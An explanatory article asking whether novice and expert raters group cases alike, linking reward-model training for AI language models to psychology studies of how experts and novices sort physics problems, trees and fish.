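# Do novice raters group cases the way experts do when giving feedback to AI?

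## Raters, groupings and why they matter for training AI

Companies train and test AI language models partly using human judgments. A rater reads what a model wrote and scores it, or reads two versions and picks the better one. Some raters are experts, with training or long practice in the field they judge, and many are novices, who have neither. Psychologists have reported that novices and experts see different similarities among the same problems. If so, it matters for AI training whether novices' ratings can substitute for experts' ratings.

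*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for the software that scores AI answers, includes several replies to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom. A short reply says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, because it is both alive and dead until someone looks. A longer one gives the same account, adds a flourish about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and calls the phenomenon entanglement. The longer reply sounds fuller but is wrong, because superposition is one system being in several states at once, while entanglement is a link between the states of separate systems. (The atom and the cat do become entangled in a full treatment, but the reply explains entanglement as being alive and dead at once, which is superposition.) A reader who has never studied the subject would not know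 the difference between the two terms.

Ordinary users can sincerely prefer the worse answer, though the evidence here comes from very few cases. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of a sample of 50, in which 12 responses made factual claims and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something.

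### From comparisons to a reward model

In a preference comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such data come from both paid work and consumer use. AI judges now make some of the choices too.

Developers have meant different things by "better". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's team in 2022 picked raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by how well they agreed. A DeepMind team asked raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Spotting financial advice takes less knowledge than judging whether it is sound, so the expertise a rating needs depends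 partly on the instructions.

Developers then fit a reward model, a model that learns from the comparisons to give any answer y to a prompt x a single score, R(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction. For the cat question, Liu and colleagues report that one publicly available reward model gave the short correct answer 4.48 and the long wrong one 4.66. The difference is 0.18, and σ(0.18) = 1/(1 + 0.835) ≈ 0.545. The formula therefore predicts that the wrong answer wins about 54 or 55 of every hundred comparisons.

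Fitting adjusts the model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), which has no term for who made the choice. If a physicist compared the two cat answers and chose the short one, the pair would add −ln 0.455 ≈ 0.79 to the sum being averaged, and training would push the short answer's score towards overtaking the long one's. If a novice chose the long answer, the pair would add 0.61, and training would widen the long answer's lead, which is the wrong direction.

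Once fitted, the reward model supplies the training signal for another model, which writes answers for users. (Developers also use other signals, including automatic checks of whether an answer is right, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria to score one by one.) The writing model produces new answers that no rater has seen, and some are unlike anything in the rated set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift among the common sources of error in preference data and suggests collecting fresh ratings as training goes on. Between rounds of rating, the reward model has to apply old judgments to new cases, and its accuracy depends on how well it recognizes which new cases resemble which old ones.

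### Surface features, deep structure and groupings

A surface feature is a property someone can see without knowing the field, such as an answer's length, its bullet points, or an object mentioned in a problem. Deep structure is the principle or relation that determines how a case should be handled, such as the physical law that solves a problem or the distinction between superposition and entanglement. A person's grouping is how they sort cases into sets they treat as alike. The idea that novices group by surface features and experts by deep structure comes largely from a 1981 experiment by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser on physics problems.

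Surface features tempt raters because they often go together with quality, but in some fields the two are nearly unrelated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between how relevant an answer was to the question and whether it was legally correct. A layperson who could tell that an answer was on topic would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether it got the law right.

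The cat question is a conflict case, a comparison in which surface features favour one answer and deep structure favours the other. Liu and colleagues produced many of these by building what amounts to a crossed set, in which every surface feature occurs with every deep structure. They wrote each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists) and paired every correct version with every incorrect one. When the incorrect answer had the richer style, one of the strongest reward models of 2024 picked the correct answer 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

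In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared reward models' preferences with the majority vote of three human raters on each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and on vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have learned a strong preference for jargon from a slight one in the ratings. When the researchers added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, average disagreement with humans fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This suggests that the ratings were part of the cause, but leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

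That experiment compared models with people rather than novices with experts, and it had no sorting task. Its results make it plausible that small habits of raters grow once a reward model generalises from them. They can't show whether novices have more of those habits than experts, or whether the habits come from how raters group cases.

### Agreeing on verdicts and agreeing on groupings

Discussions of rater quality often conflate whether novices and experts give the same verdict on a case with whether they treat the same cases as alike. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other.

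Suppose an AI model gives three pieces of advice:

1. A person on warfarin, a blood thinner, should take aspirin for a headache.
2. A healthy person should take twice the maximum dose of paracetamol for a headache.
3. A person on warfarin should take ibuprofen for a sprained ankle.

A novice and a pharmacist both reject all three, so their verdicts match. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Here the novice picks the third case, because the others concern headaches. The pharmacist picks the second, because it is an overdose that threatens the liver, while the others risk serious bleeding. They agree on only one of the three possible pairs, since both separate the second case from the third. The difference would matter if a fourth case arrived, such as someone on warfarin taking ibuprofen for a toothache. The pharmacist would recognize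 the bleeding risk from the first and third cases, but the novice may think the case is new.

Two raters can also group cases identically and disagree on every verdict. Suppose a long-term warfarin patient has learned to sort such advice by drug interaction, exactly as the pharmacist does. For each interaction, the two compare an answer that forbids the painkiller with one that allows a short course with extra blood tests. The patient always prefers the strict answer and the pharmacist the permissive one, because they weigh the risk differently.

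Even when novices and experts reach the same verdict, this is weaker evidence than it seems that they see the cases the same way, because a verdict can depend on which raters are included. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people interpreted identical questions differently or made up a preference on the spot. In two sets of AI ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

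### Measuring agreement with kappa

Most studies that compare raters report verdict agreement, and many use kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard version for two raters, due to Jacob Cohen:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance. In an invented example, a novice and an expert each accept or reject 100 answers.

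| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice accepts** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Novice rejects** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The novice and the expert agree on 80 + 5 = 85 answers, so P_o = 0.85. The novice accepts 90% of answers and the expert 85%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and both reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. That makes P_e = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32. Kappa is much lower than P_o because both people accept most answers, so most of their agreement would be expected by chance.

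Whether a kappa of 0.32 is bad depends on the task. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "substantial", but James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. Some researchers then prefer AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, and for the table above it is about 0.81. Both statistics summarize the same hundred answers, so it helps to look at the counts in the table. For catching bad answers, the most important count is that the novice accepted 10 of the 15 answers the expert rejected.

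None of this measures grouping. A table of verdicts has one entry per answer, but a grouping records which pairs of answers a rater puts together, so it can't be calculated from the table. Researchers have to collect groupings directly, with a sorting task or an odd-one-out task.

### Who rates AI outputs

Developers publish little about who rates their models, so the public evidence comes mainly from research papers and reporting on the labour market. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 human labelling and rating tasks from 1,603 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 at major conferences and in a journal on language processing. The papers report the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but that figure is inflated because it includes tasks classed as needing no special knowledge. When those are excluded,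 expertise is unreported for 361 of the remaining 1,600 or so tasks, a little over a fifth.

Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0%, while tasks with highly expert raters rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. The expertise figures are uncertain because two people coding the same task for level of expertise agreed only 52% of the time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers describe their procedures less fully when people are evaluating a model's output than when they are building a dataset, so documentation is least complete for the work where the difference between novice and expert raters matters.

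Studies define "expert" differently, so a finding that experts agree with the crowd means different things in different studies. The 36 writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI-written text, needed at least a bachelor's degree, and seven had studied engineering, computing or similar subjects. For *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI can reproduce research code, each expert had to meet at least two of three conditions: (1) a doctorate or several peer-reviewed papers, (2) two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and (3) experience as a reviewer or comparable standing.

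Commercial work has also moved towards specialists, though it still uses general raters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than four million US dollars a day. These figures cover rating as well as other tasks, such as writing examples, so they don't show what share of preference comparisons experts made.

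### Two separate literatures

The direct evidence on grouping comes mostly from psychology and education research, where experimenters ask people to sort physics problems and other material unrelated to AI. The evidence on ratings comes mostly from AI research, where raters score or choose between outputs but seldom say which ones belong together. Even within AI research, Gehrmann (2025) found in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that work on reward models and work on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other, although both methods score the same kind of text. Few studies have asked novices and experts to sort the same AI outputs. When a crowd and a panel of specialists rate those outputs differently, they may be grouping them differently, but carelessness, different instructions or different values could also explain the disagreement.

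## Physics problems: the original sorting experiment and its replications

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) tested the idea that people who read a physics problem quickly decide what type it is, and that the type brings to mind the knowledge they use to solve it. If so, someone who thinks in unhelpful types would start with the wrong knowledge. The tests were two sorting tasks and some interviews, all on mechanics, the physics of forces and motion.

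### Study One: sorting textbook problems

The experts were eight advanced PhD students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person received 24 problems typed on cards, three from each of eight chapters of a standard textbook, and sorted them by how they would be solved. They had no pencil or paper, which kept them from working out the answers first. Everyone sorted the cards twice and then explained their piles.

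The experts and novices made almost the same number of piles, averaging 8.4 and 8.6 respectively. An expert's four largest piles held 80% of the problems on average, and a novice's held 74%. People in both groups largely reproduced their own piles when they sorted the problems a second time. The experts took 18 minutes on the first sort, or about 45 seconds a problem, while the novices took 12 minutes, or about 30 seconds a problem. On the second sort, the experts took 4.6 minutes and the novices 5.5. Chi and colleagues suggest that the experts needed the extra time on the first sort to work out which principle applied.

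Novices and experts grouped different problems together. All eight novices paired a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, and one novice described the pair as "circular things". Seven of the eight also paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts grouped one of those inclined-plane problems with a problem about a block and a spring. These two problems look different, but both can be solved using conservation of energy (the rule that energy changes form without being lost).

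The labels people gave their piles followed the same pattern. Chi and colleagues counted 20 different labels, and the two groups shared only five: angular motion, momentum, centre of mass, work and springs. The experts' largest categories included Newton's second law, energy and momentum, while the novices' included springs and inclined planes. But two experts had a pile for springs, and two novices had one for momentum principles.

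However, a pile's label doesn't reliably show which cards are in it. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, point out that two people can each make a five-card pile called "conservation of energy" and have only two cards in common. A count of labels would treat the two piles as identical. Conversely, a novice's "springs" pile and an expert's "energy" pile might contain many of the same cards, because springs often appear in energy problems.

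### Study Two: separating objects from laws

To separate the two explanations, Chi and colleagues used 20 problems that roughly crossed objects with physical laws. The objects included pulleys, springs, inclined planes and colliding blocks, and the laws concerned forces, energy and momentum. If novices sort by object and experts by law, their piles should now look quite different.

One pair of problems had the same wording except for the question at the end. A man of mass M₁ holds a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block of mass M₂, and he lowers himself a distance X to the ground. One version asks for the tension T in the rope. Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration, gives one equation for the man and one for the block:

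$$M_1 g - T = M_1 a, \qquad T - M_2 g = M_2 a \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{2M_1M_2\,g}{M_1+M_2}$$

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the acceleration of the man and the block. The other version asks how fast the man hits the ground. If he starts from rest, the quickest method is to set the energy lost in height equal to the energy gained in motion:

$$(M_1-M_2)\,gX = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1+M_2)\,v^2$$

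A novice would probably group these two problems together because both have a man, a rope and a pulley, while an expert would probably separate them because one is a force problem and the other is an energy problem.

The speed can also be found from forces, since the two force equations give the acceleration and v² = 2aX then gives the same answer as the energy method. A physicist could therefore correctly put both problems in a pile called "Newton's second law". Chi and colleagues knew that some of their problems had two solutions. They classified each of these by whichever solution seemed simplest or most elegant to Andrew Judkis, the engineering student who assembled the set. Mason and Singh asked several physics professors about this rule in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016; study first published in 2011). The professors disagreed, and many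 thought that any correct method should count as expert-like, so Mason and Singh decided not to repeat Study Two.

The evidence from Study Two is also thinner than its fame suggests. Chi and colleagues present the sorts of only four people, with no totals for groups:

- A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted almost entirely by object, with piles such as "spring", "inclined plane" and "rotation".
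- A graduate student sorted by the three laws, but placed four problems differently from the experimenters.
- A professor differed from the experimenters on only one problem, after already spending considerable time on how to solve each of them for another task.
- A fourth-year physics student, whom the experimenters called an advanced novice, mixed the two approaches.

The fourth-year student recognised force problems as a type, but divided them into separate piles for pulleys, springs and inclined planes. He also kept two sets of spring problems apart, because he thought one should be solved using energy and the other using forces. Chi and colleagues saw this as a stage on the way to expertise, in which students begin to use principles but still tie them to particular objects. That is plausible, but one student isn't enough to show that students usually go through this stage.

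The novice also had a pile called "Conservation of Energy". It held two problems that the experimenters had worded in terms of energy to mislead sorters, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. This is good evidence that a novice can use an expert's label for a superficial reason. Two experts later said that one of the problems also needed conservation of energy, which slightly weakens the evidence.

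### What experts add to the surface features

To learn what people knew about their categories, Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type, such as "inclined plane". One novice described the angle of the plane, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned energy conservation only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and energy conservation, explained when each applied, and then described the same physical details as the novice.

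In a separate task, eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The two groups chose largely the same words, though the experts circled fewer, nearly all of which the novices had circled too. The experts therefore seem to have noticed the same surface features and inferred more from them. In interviews, two physicists who had often taught mechanics mentioned features such as "before and after situation" or "no external force", which a reader has to work out from the description.

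One problem shows how this affects the answer. A block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring, and the task is to find the spring's maximum compression. An expert thought of energy soon after reading about the drop, and planned to set the block's energy at the top equal to the spring's energy at the bottom. A novice recalled F = Mg for gravity and F = kx for springs, where k is the spring's stiffness and x its compression, and set the two forces equal. That gives x = Mg/k, the compression at which the block could sit still. The falling block is still moving at that point, and the maximum compression is at least twice as large.

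### Ordinary problems and crossed sets

By 2012 other researchers had cited the 1981 paper more than 3,000 times, and some had applied its approach to wine, dinosaurs and *Star Wars*. Wolf and colleagues conclude from an informal survey of physics education researchers that most attempts to replicate the original result fail and that the failures go unpublished. This is weak evidence, but *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), which includes a test of how the AI model GPT-5 sorts exam problems, also calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate".

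G. Henry Veldhuis made one of the earliest replication attempts, in a 1986 dissertation and a 1990 article. According to Wolf and colleagues, he recruited 94 introductory students, five students who had just finished a course in classical mechanics, and 20 physics professors. Each person sorted one of four sets of problems. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from two of the sets, one that imitated the original 24 cards and another that was a similar collection of textbook exercises.

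His other two sets crossed surface features with physical laws. One contained 16 problems, with a spring problem, a ramp problem, a pulley problem and a problem built around other physical arrangements or terms for each of four laws. The other crossed two surface features with two laws. The professors did sort these sets by law, as Chi and colleagues had reported. The introductory students showed what Veldhuis called "more complex behavior" and didn't simply sort by object, even with these sets.

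The grid helps explain why the ordinary sets failed. Sixteen cards make 120 possible pairs. A perfect sort by object puts 24 of those pairs together, and a perfect sort by law puts a different 24 together. With textbook problems, the two sorts would produce many of the same pairs, because certain objects tend to go with certain laws. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* describes a comparable task in biology, designed to distinguish sorting by type of organism from sorting by deeper features.

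A crossed set is therefore useful for finding out what someone is sorting by, but it is a poor measure of how much the difference matters in everyday work. The experimenter has filled the set with cases where surface features and deep structure suggest different groupings, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

### Hundreds of students

Mason and Singh tested much larger groups of novices. They gave 25 mechanics problems to 180 students in a calculus-based introductory course and 223 in two algebra-based courses, as well as to 21 graduate students and seven professors. They wanted to reuse the original problems, but Chi told them that the team had thrown away those not mentioned in the paper. Mason and Singh included the seven remaining problems in the version that one algebra-based class of 109 students sorted.

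The table compares the share of people who used each label in 1981 with the share among Mason and Singh's students who sorted the version without the old problems.

| Label | Novices, 1981 (8) | Experts, 1981 (8) | Algebra-based students (114) | Calculus-based students (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | – | 19% | 18% |
| Pulleys | 37.5% | – | 6% | 2% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 52% | 30% |
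| Friction | 25% | – | 52% | 27% |
| Newton's laws | – | 75% | 19% | 38% |
| Energy principles | – | 75% | 35% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| Linear motion | – | 25% | 42% | 63% |

Chi and colleagues listed only labels that more than one person in a group had used, so a dash could mean that one novice had used the label. Mason and Singh treated the dashes as zeros and were surprised that no novice in 1981 had sorted by energy. Even if one novice had, the discrepancy would remain, because if 73% of students sort by energy, the chance of finding at most one among eight is less than one in a thousand.

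The difference in problems probably explains part of the gap, since Mason and Singh's sets had fewer springs and pulleys. It can't explain all of it, because 31% of the algebra-based class used energy principles for the seven original problems. Mason and Singh suggest that the 1981 volunteers may have taken their course some time before and forgotten it, although Chi and colleagues say they had just completed a semester. Wolf and colleagues suggest that teachers may have responded to the 1981 paper by emphasising principles in their courses.

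Most of these novices knew some of the experts' categories, but on average they put only a minority of the problems where an expert would. Mason and Singh, guided by three professors, rated a placement as good only if the student's category reflected the physics needed for that problem. The calculus-based students put an average of 34.4% of problems in good categories, and the algebra-based students who sorted the same version averaged 18.7%.

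The graduate students did better than the calculus-based students, though the two groups overlapped a lot. The professors did much better than both, and the gap between professors and graduate students was larger than the gap between graduate students and introductory students. The experts in Chi and colleagues' 1981 study were PhD students, so by Mason and Singh's standard, that study compared beginners with a middle group.

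In Singh's 2009 study, some of the graduate students, who were teaching assistants, also tried to sort the problems as their own students would. Wolf and colleagues report that these sorts were better than those of actual introductory students, so the teaching assistants had overestimated their students. Experts may therefore be unreliable guides to how novices group cases, which is a reason to ask the novices themselves.

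Interviews also revealed that sorting problems poorly doesn't always mean poor knowledge, because a sort also reflects what a person thinks makes a useful category. One student put a problem under "friction" even though he knew it also belonged to the more general category of forces. He thought "force" was too vague because it would cover so many problems, and some graduate students gave similar reasons. The professors were comfortable with broad categories, and often added a narrower one such as "tension" alongside the main principle.

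### Experts misled by appearances

Some professors also placed a problem under the wrong principle, then corrected it when Mason and Singh asked them to think again. Mason and Singh compare this to an older finding about Berkeley professors, many of whom said that a pendulum's acceleration is zero at the lowest point of its swing. A block bouncing on a spring moves in a similar way and does have zero acceleration at its midpoint, but a pendulum travels in a curve, so it is still accelerating there.

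Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found the same weakness in an experiment where people judged whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on deep structure, but similar surface features clearly harmed their performance. This suggests that experts don't simply ignore surface features, and are sometimes misled by them.

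Novices also varied. They relied mainly on surface features but could use principles under some conditions. Hardiman and colleagues compared novices with the same amount of experience and found that those who reasoned more from principles grouped problems more like experts and solved problems better. Most studies would count these novices as equally inexperienced, yet their grouping was linked to their skill. This doesn't establish that the grouping caused the skill, since better students may simply be better at both.

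### When the experts have no agreed answer

Professors sort introductory mechanics problems into very similar groups. In *Categorization of Quantum Mechanics Problems by Professors and Students* (2016, first published in 2010), Lin and Singh found much less agreement on harder material. Six professors and 22 advanced undergraduates sorted 20 problems in quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles. Three of the professors then scored everyone's categories without knowing whose they were. For each problem, each of the three gave two points for a good category, one for a moderate one and none for a poor one, so the maximum score was six.

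The professors' sorts scored higher overall than the students', but no professor averaged five or more. The scorers often disagreed, and sometimes preferred someone else's category to their own. Two of them disliked calling categories "good" or "poor". None of this had happened when professors scored sorts of introductory problems. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Patterns of Student Reasoning Difficulties* (2015), the students' scores were spread fairly evenly, from close to the professors' level to extremely low.

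An earlier incident had partly inspired the study. A professor had taught students to calculate how a particle's state changes over time, using a particle trapped in a box. When an exam asked for the same calculation with a free particle, two students complained that the course hadn't covered it, apparently because they thought the method applied only to a particle in a box.

That is what the 1981 result would predict, but the professors also grouped problems by physical setting. They often made a pile for "hydrogen atom", usually alongside one for the method of solution. The scorers gave "hydrogen atom" at least half marks on three of the four problems about it, but gave "infinite square well" (the technical name for the box) less than half marks on all four of its problems. Some professors explained that the hydrogen atom is a standard model for thinking about other systems. Others said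 they had used different "zoom factors" for different problems, focusing sometimes on the setting and sometimes on the method.

So experts can sensibly group problems by an object named in them, if they know that a useful body of theory applies to that object. This makes it harder to separate surface features from deep structure. It also means that in some fields novices have no single expert grouping to match, so a fair comparison has to measure how much experts differ from one another.

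### Measuring the distance between two sorts

Wolf and colleagues developed a measure that can do this without anyone deciding in advance which sort is correct. Their experts were 18 physics professors, and their novices were 23 students who had completed at least one semester of introductory physics. Each person sorted 50 problems and could put a problem in more than one pile.

For a person r, let $X^r_{ij}$ be the number of piles in which that person put problems i and j together. The distance D between two people r and s adds up how much these numbers differ over all pairs of problems:

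$$D(r,s) = \sum_{i<j}\left|X^r_{ij}-X^s_{ij}\right|$$

The condition i < j means each pair counts once. Wolf and colleagues write the same quantity as half of a sum that counts every pair twice. When each problem goes in only one pile, the distance is the number of pairs that one person puts together and the other keeps apart.

In a set of four physics problems, A and B involve springs, while C and D involve ramps. A and C are solved using energy, and B and D using forces. A novice sorts the problems by object into {A, B} and {C, D}, while an expert sorts them by law into {A, C} and {B, D}.

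| Pair | Novice | Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The distance between the novice and the expert is 4. If a third person puts all four problems in one pile because they are all about mechanics, and a fourth person gives each problem its own pile, the distance between those two is 6, because the third person joins all six pairs and the fourth joins none. They are further apart than the novice and the expert, even though neither sorted by object or by law.

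Wolf and colleagues found something similar in their real data. They calculated the distance between each pair of their 41 participants, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data varied most. Two directions accounted for about 87% of the variation. The first, which accounted for more of it, separated "stackers", who made a few big piles and often used a card twice, from "spreaders", who made many small ones. Professors and students appeared at both ends. Only the second direction reflected expertise, with professors tending towards one end and students towards the other.

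Wolf and colleagues concluded that card sorting may reveal more about how people organise their offices or computer files than about whether they are experts. But the formula probably contributes to that result. A pile of n problems contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a pile of ten has 45 pairs, while two piles of five have only 20 between them. Someone who merges two piles can therefore score as very different from their colleagues without changing their view of the physics. With a measure that corrected for pile size, expertise might appear to matter more. Wolf and colleagues considered a standard index that corrects for chance, but it can't handle problems that appear in more than one pile.

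Personal sorting style helps explain the failed replications, whichever measure is right. With eight people in each group, a few stackers in one group could easily hide an effect of expertise or make one appear where there was none.

### How much depends on the problems

In his doctoral dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) used the same 41 sorts to study how the choice of problems affected the results. He drew 40,000 random subsets of five problems and 275,000 of ten from the original 50. For each subset, he kept only the pairs of problems within it and tested how well the sorts separated professors from students. Separation ranged from almost none to nearly complete.

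This is the clearest evidence that the choice of cases affects the size of the difference, because the people and their sorts stayed the same. But nobody sorted the smaller sets separately, and people might group ten problems differently if they saw only those ten.

Wolf then measured properties of the problems, which together accounted for about 43% of the variation in how well the ten-problem subsets separated experts from novices. The textbook chapters that the problems came from mattered most, which makes sense because chapters roughly correspond to laws, followed by the kind of procedure a problem required and then its difficulty. Easy problems separated the groups better than hard ones. Wolf suspected that the easy problems were deceptive or that students overthought them. Another possibility is that experts agree less about hard problems, as Lin and Singh found in quantum mechanics,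 which would leave no clear expert pattern to distinguish from the novices'. Wolf didn't measure surface features, so his analysis doesn't show how much they contributed.

These tests support the 1981 finding as a difference in tendency. People with more training in physics are more likely to group problems by the law needed to solve them, while those with less training tend to group them by the objects in them. Many people do some of both, and the difference can range from negligible to almost total depending on which problems they see.

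None of these experiments asked anyone to rate an answer, so applying them to AI training is an extrapolation. If raters behave like card sorters, the gap between novices and experts will depend heavily on which answers they compare. The gap should be large for conflict cases like those Liu and colleagues built, where the wrong answer is often longer and better formatted. It might be very small, even with the same raters, if the clearest and fullest answer is usually also the correct one.

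## Trees, fish and music: experts who sort in different ways

Physicists largely agree on which introductory mechanics problems belong together, although professors agreed much less about quantum problems. For plants and animals, researchers can also compare experts' groups with an independent standard, the scientific taxonomy, which groups species by common descent. Expertise doesn't always move people from surface features towards the deep structure biologists use. Some people who work with fish or trees sort them more like biologists as they gain experience, but others sort them less like biologists than novices do.

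### Fishermen, landscapers and parks workers

In 1989 Boster and Johnson reported that commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish matched the scientific taxonomy less closely than novices' groupings did. Medin, Ross and colleagues, in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, suggest that the fishermen may have grouped the fish according to their own purposes. Novices would have had little besides appearance to sort by. Related fish often look alike, so people who sort by appearance can come close to the scientific taxonomy even if they don't know the taxonomy.

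Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran found something similar among tree experts around Chicago in 1997. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the 24 participants: five taxonomists who worked mainly in research and education, nine landscapers who placed trees in suitable settings, and ten parks workers who planted, pruned, treated and removed them. Each expert sorted cards naming 48 local species into piles of trees that "go together by nature", then merged the piles into larger ones and split them into smaller ones until further changes made no sense to them. This produced a hierarchy of piles for each expert, in which the number of steps between two species measured how different the expert considered them.

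Most of the groups followed botanical relationships or the form of the tree. The landscapers made the most groups based on use, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees, while the taxonomists made none. The parks workers' main practical group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Overall, the parks workers' and taxonomists' groups were closer to the scientific taxonomy than the landscapers' groups were.

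What counts as deep structure depends on the job, so the landscapers' way of sorting doesn't show that they were less expert. A landscaper choosing a tree for a pavement needs to know whether it can survive there. Two distantly related species may both be good choices, so "street tree" is a deeper category than "maple" for that decision.

### Goals as an explanation

Medin and colleagues propose that the effect of expertise depends on experts' goals. Experience should bring their sorts closer to the scientific taxonomy if their goals follow it, but weaken the match if their goals call for different groupings, as landscapers' goals do.

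Birdwatchers are a useful check because they aim to identify species. The hypothesis implies that expert birdwatchers should sort birds more like scientists than novices do, and Bailenson and colleagues found in 2002 that they did. However, this is a fairly weak test, because Medin and colleagues offer the hypothesis as a summary of published findings, including the one on birds. In a stronger test, researchers would write down a group's goals and predict how its members would sort the cards before handing them out.

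The parks workers' jobs are as practical as the landscapers', yet they sorted trees more like the taxonomists did. A plausible explanation is that some diseases attack particular kinds of tree, as Dutch elm disease attacks elms, so people who treat sick trees have a use for botanical groups. But someone who knew only the two job descriptions might have predicted the opposite result.

Experts also have less room to improve on novices when novices already sort well. In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, Boster recounts an experiment in which American undergraduates sorted South American birds. The students had no formal training in zoology and didn't know the species, but their sorts agreed considerably with those of scientists and of two Amazonian peoples, the Awajún and the Wambis. Agreement was stronger for birds such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers than for songbirds, which diversified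 more recently and form less distinct groups. Birds differ from a crossed set of physics problems because evolution has tied their visible features to their ancestry, so a novice can often get the right groups by looking.

### Anglers with the same practice

The goals hypothesis also implies that people with the same goals and activities should sort more alike as they become expert. Medin and colleagues tested this in north central Wisconsin with 16 Menominee and 16 majority-culture fish experts. The Menominee are a Native American nation, and the majority-culture experts were European Americans living nearby. The researchers chose people who knew the local species and had been nominated by other anglers. The Menominee experts had fished for an average of 44 years and the others for 37.5, and none had formal training in the study of fish.

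The two groups mostly caught the same species by the same methods. Both fished for food and for sport, but the Menominee cared somewhat more about food and the majority-culture experts about sport. Each person sorted 44 species into piles that go together "by nature", then merged and split the piles as the tree experts had done. The researchers avoided asking for "similar" fish because, in earlier work, people other than undergraduates had typically asked "similar in what respects?"

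The experts' explanations of their piles differed sharply.

| Reason given for a pile | Majority-culture experts | Menominee experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy or physical form | 62% | 33% |
| Goals, such as sport or bait | 32% | 27% |
| Ecology, such as habitat | 6% | 40% |

The piles themselves differed less. Cultural consensus analysis, a statistical test for shared patterns, showed one overall pattern common to both groups and another shared only by the Menominee. The Menominee experts placed trout near suckers and baitfish, which often live in the same rivers. The majority-culture experts placed trout near other desirable fish and put suckers among the "garbage fish". Twelve of them used that label or an equivalent for some group, compared with five of the Menominee.

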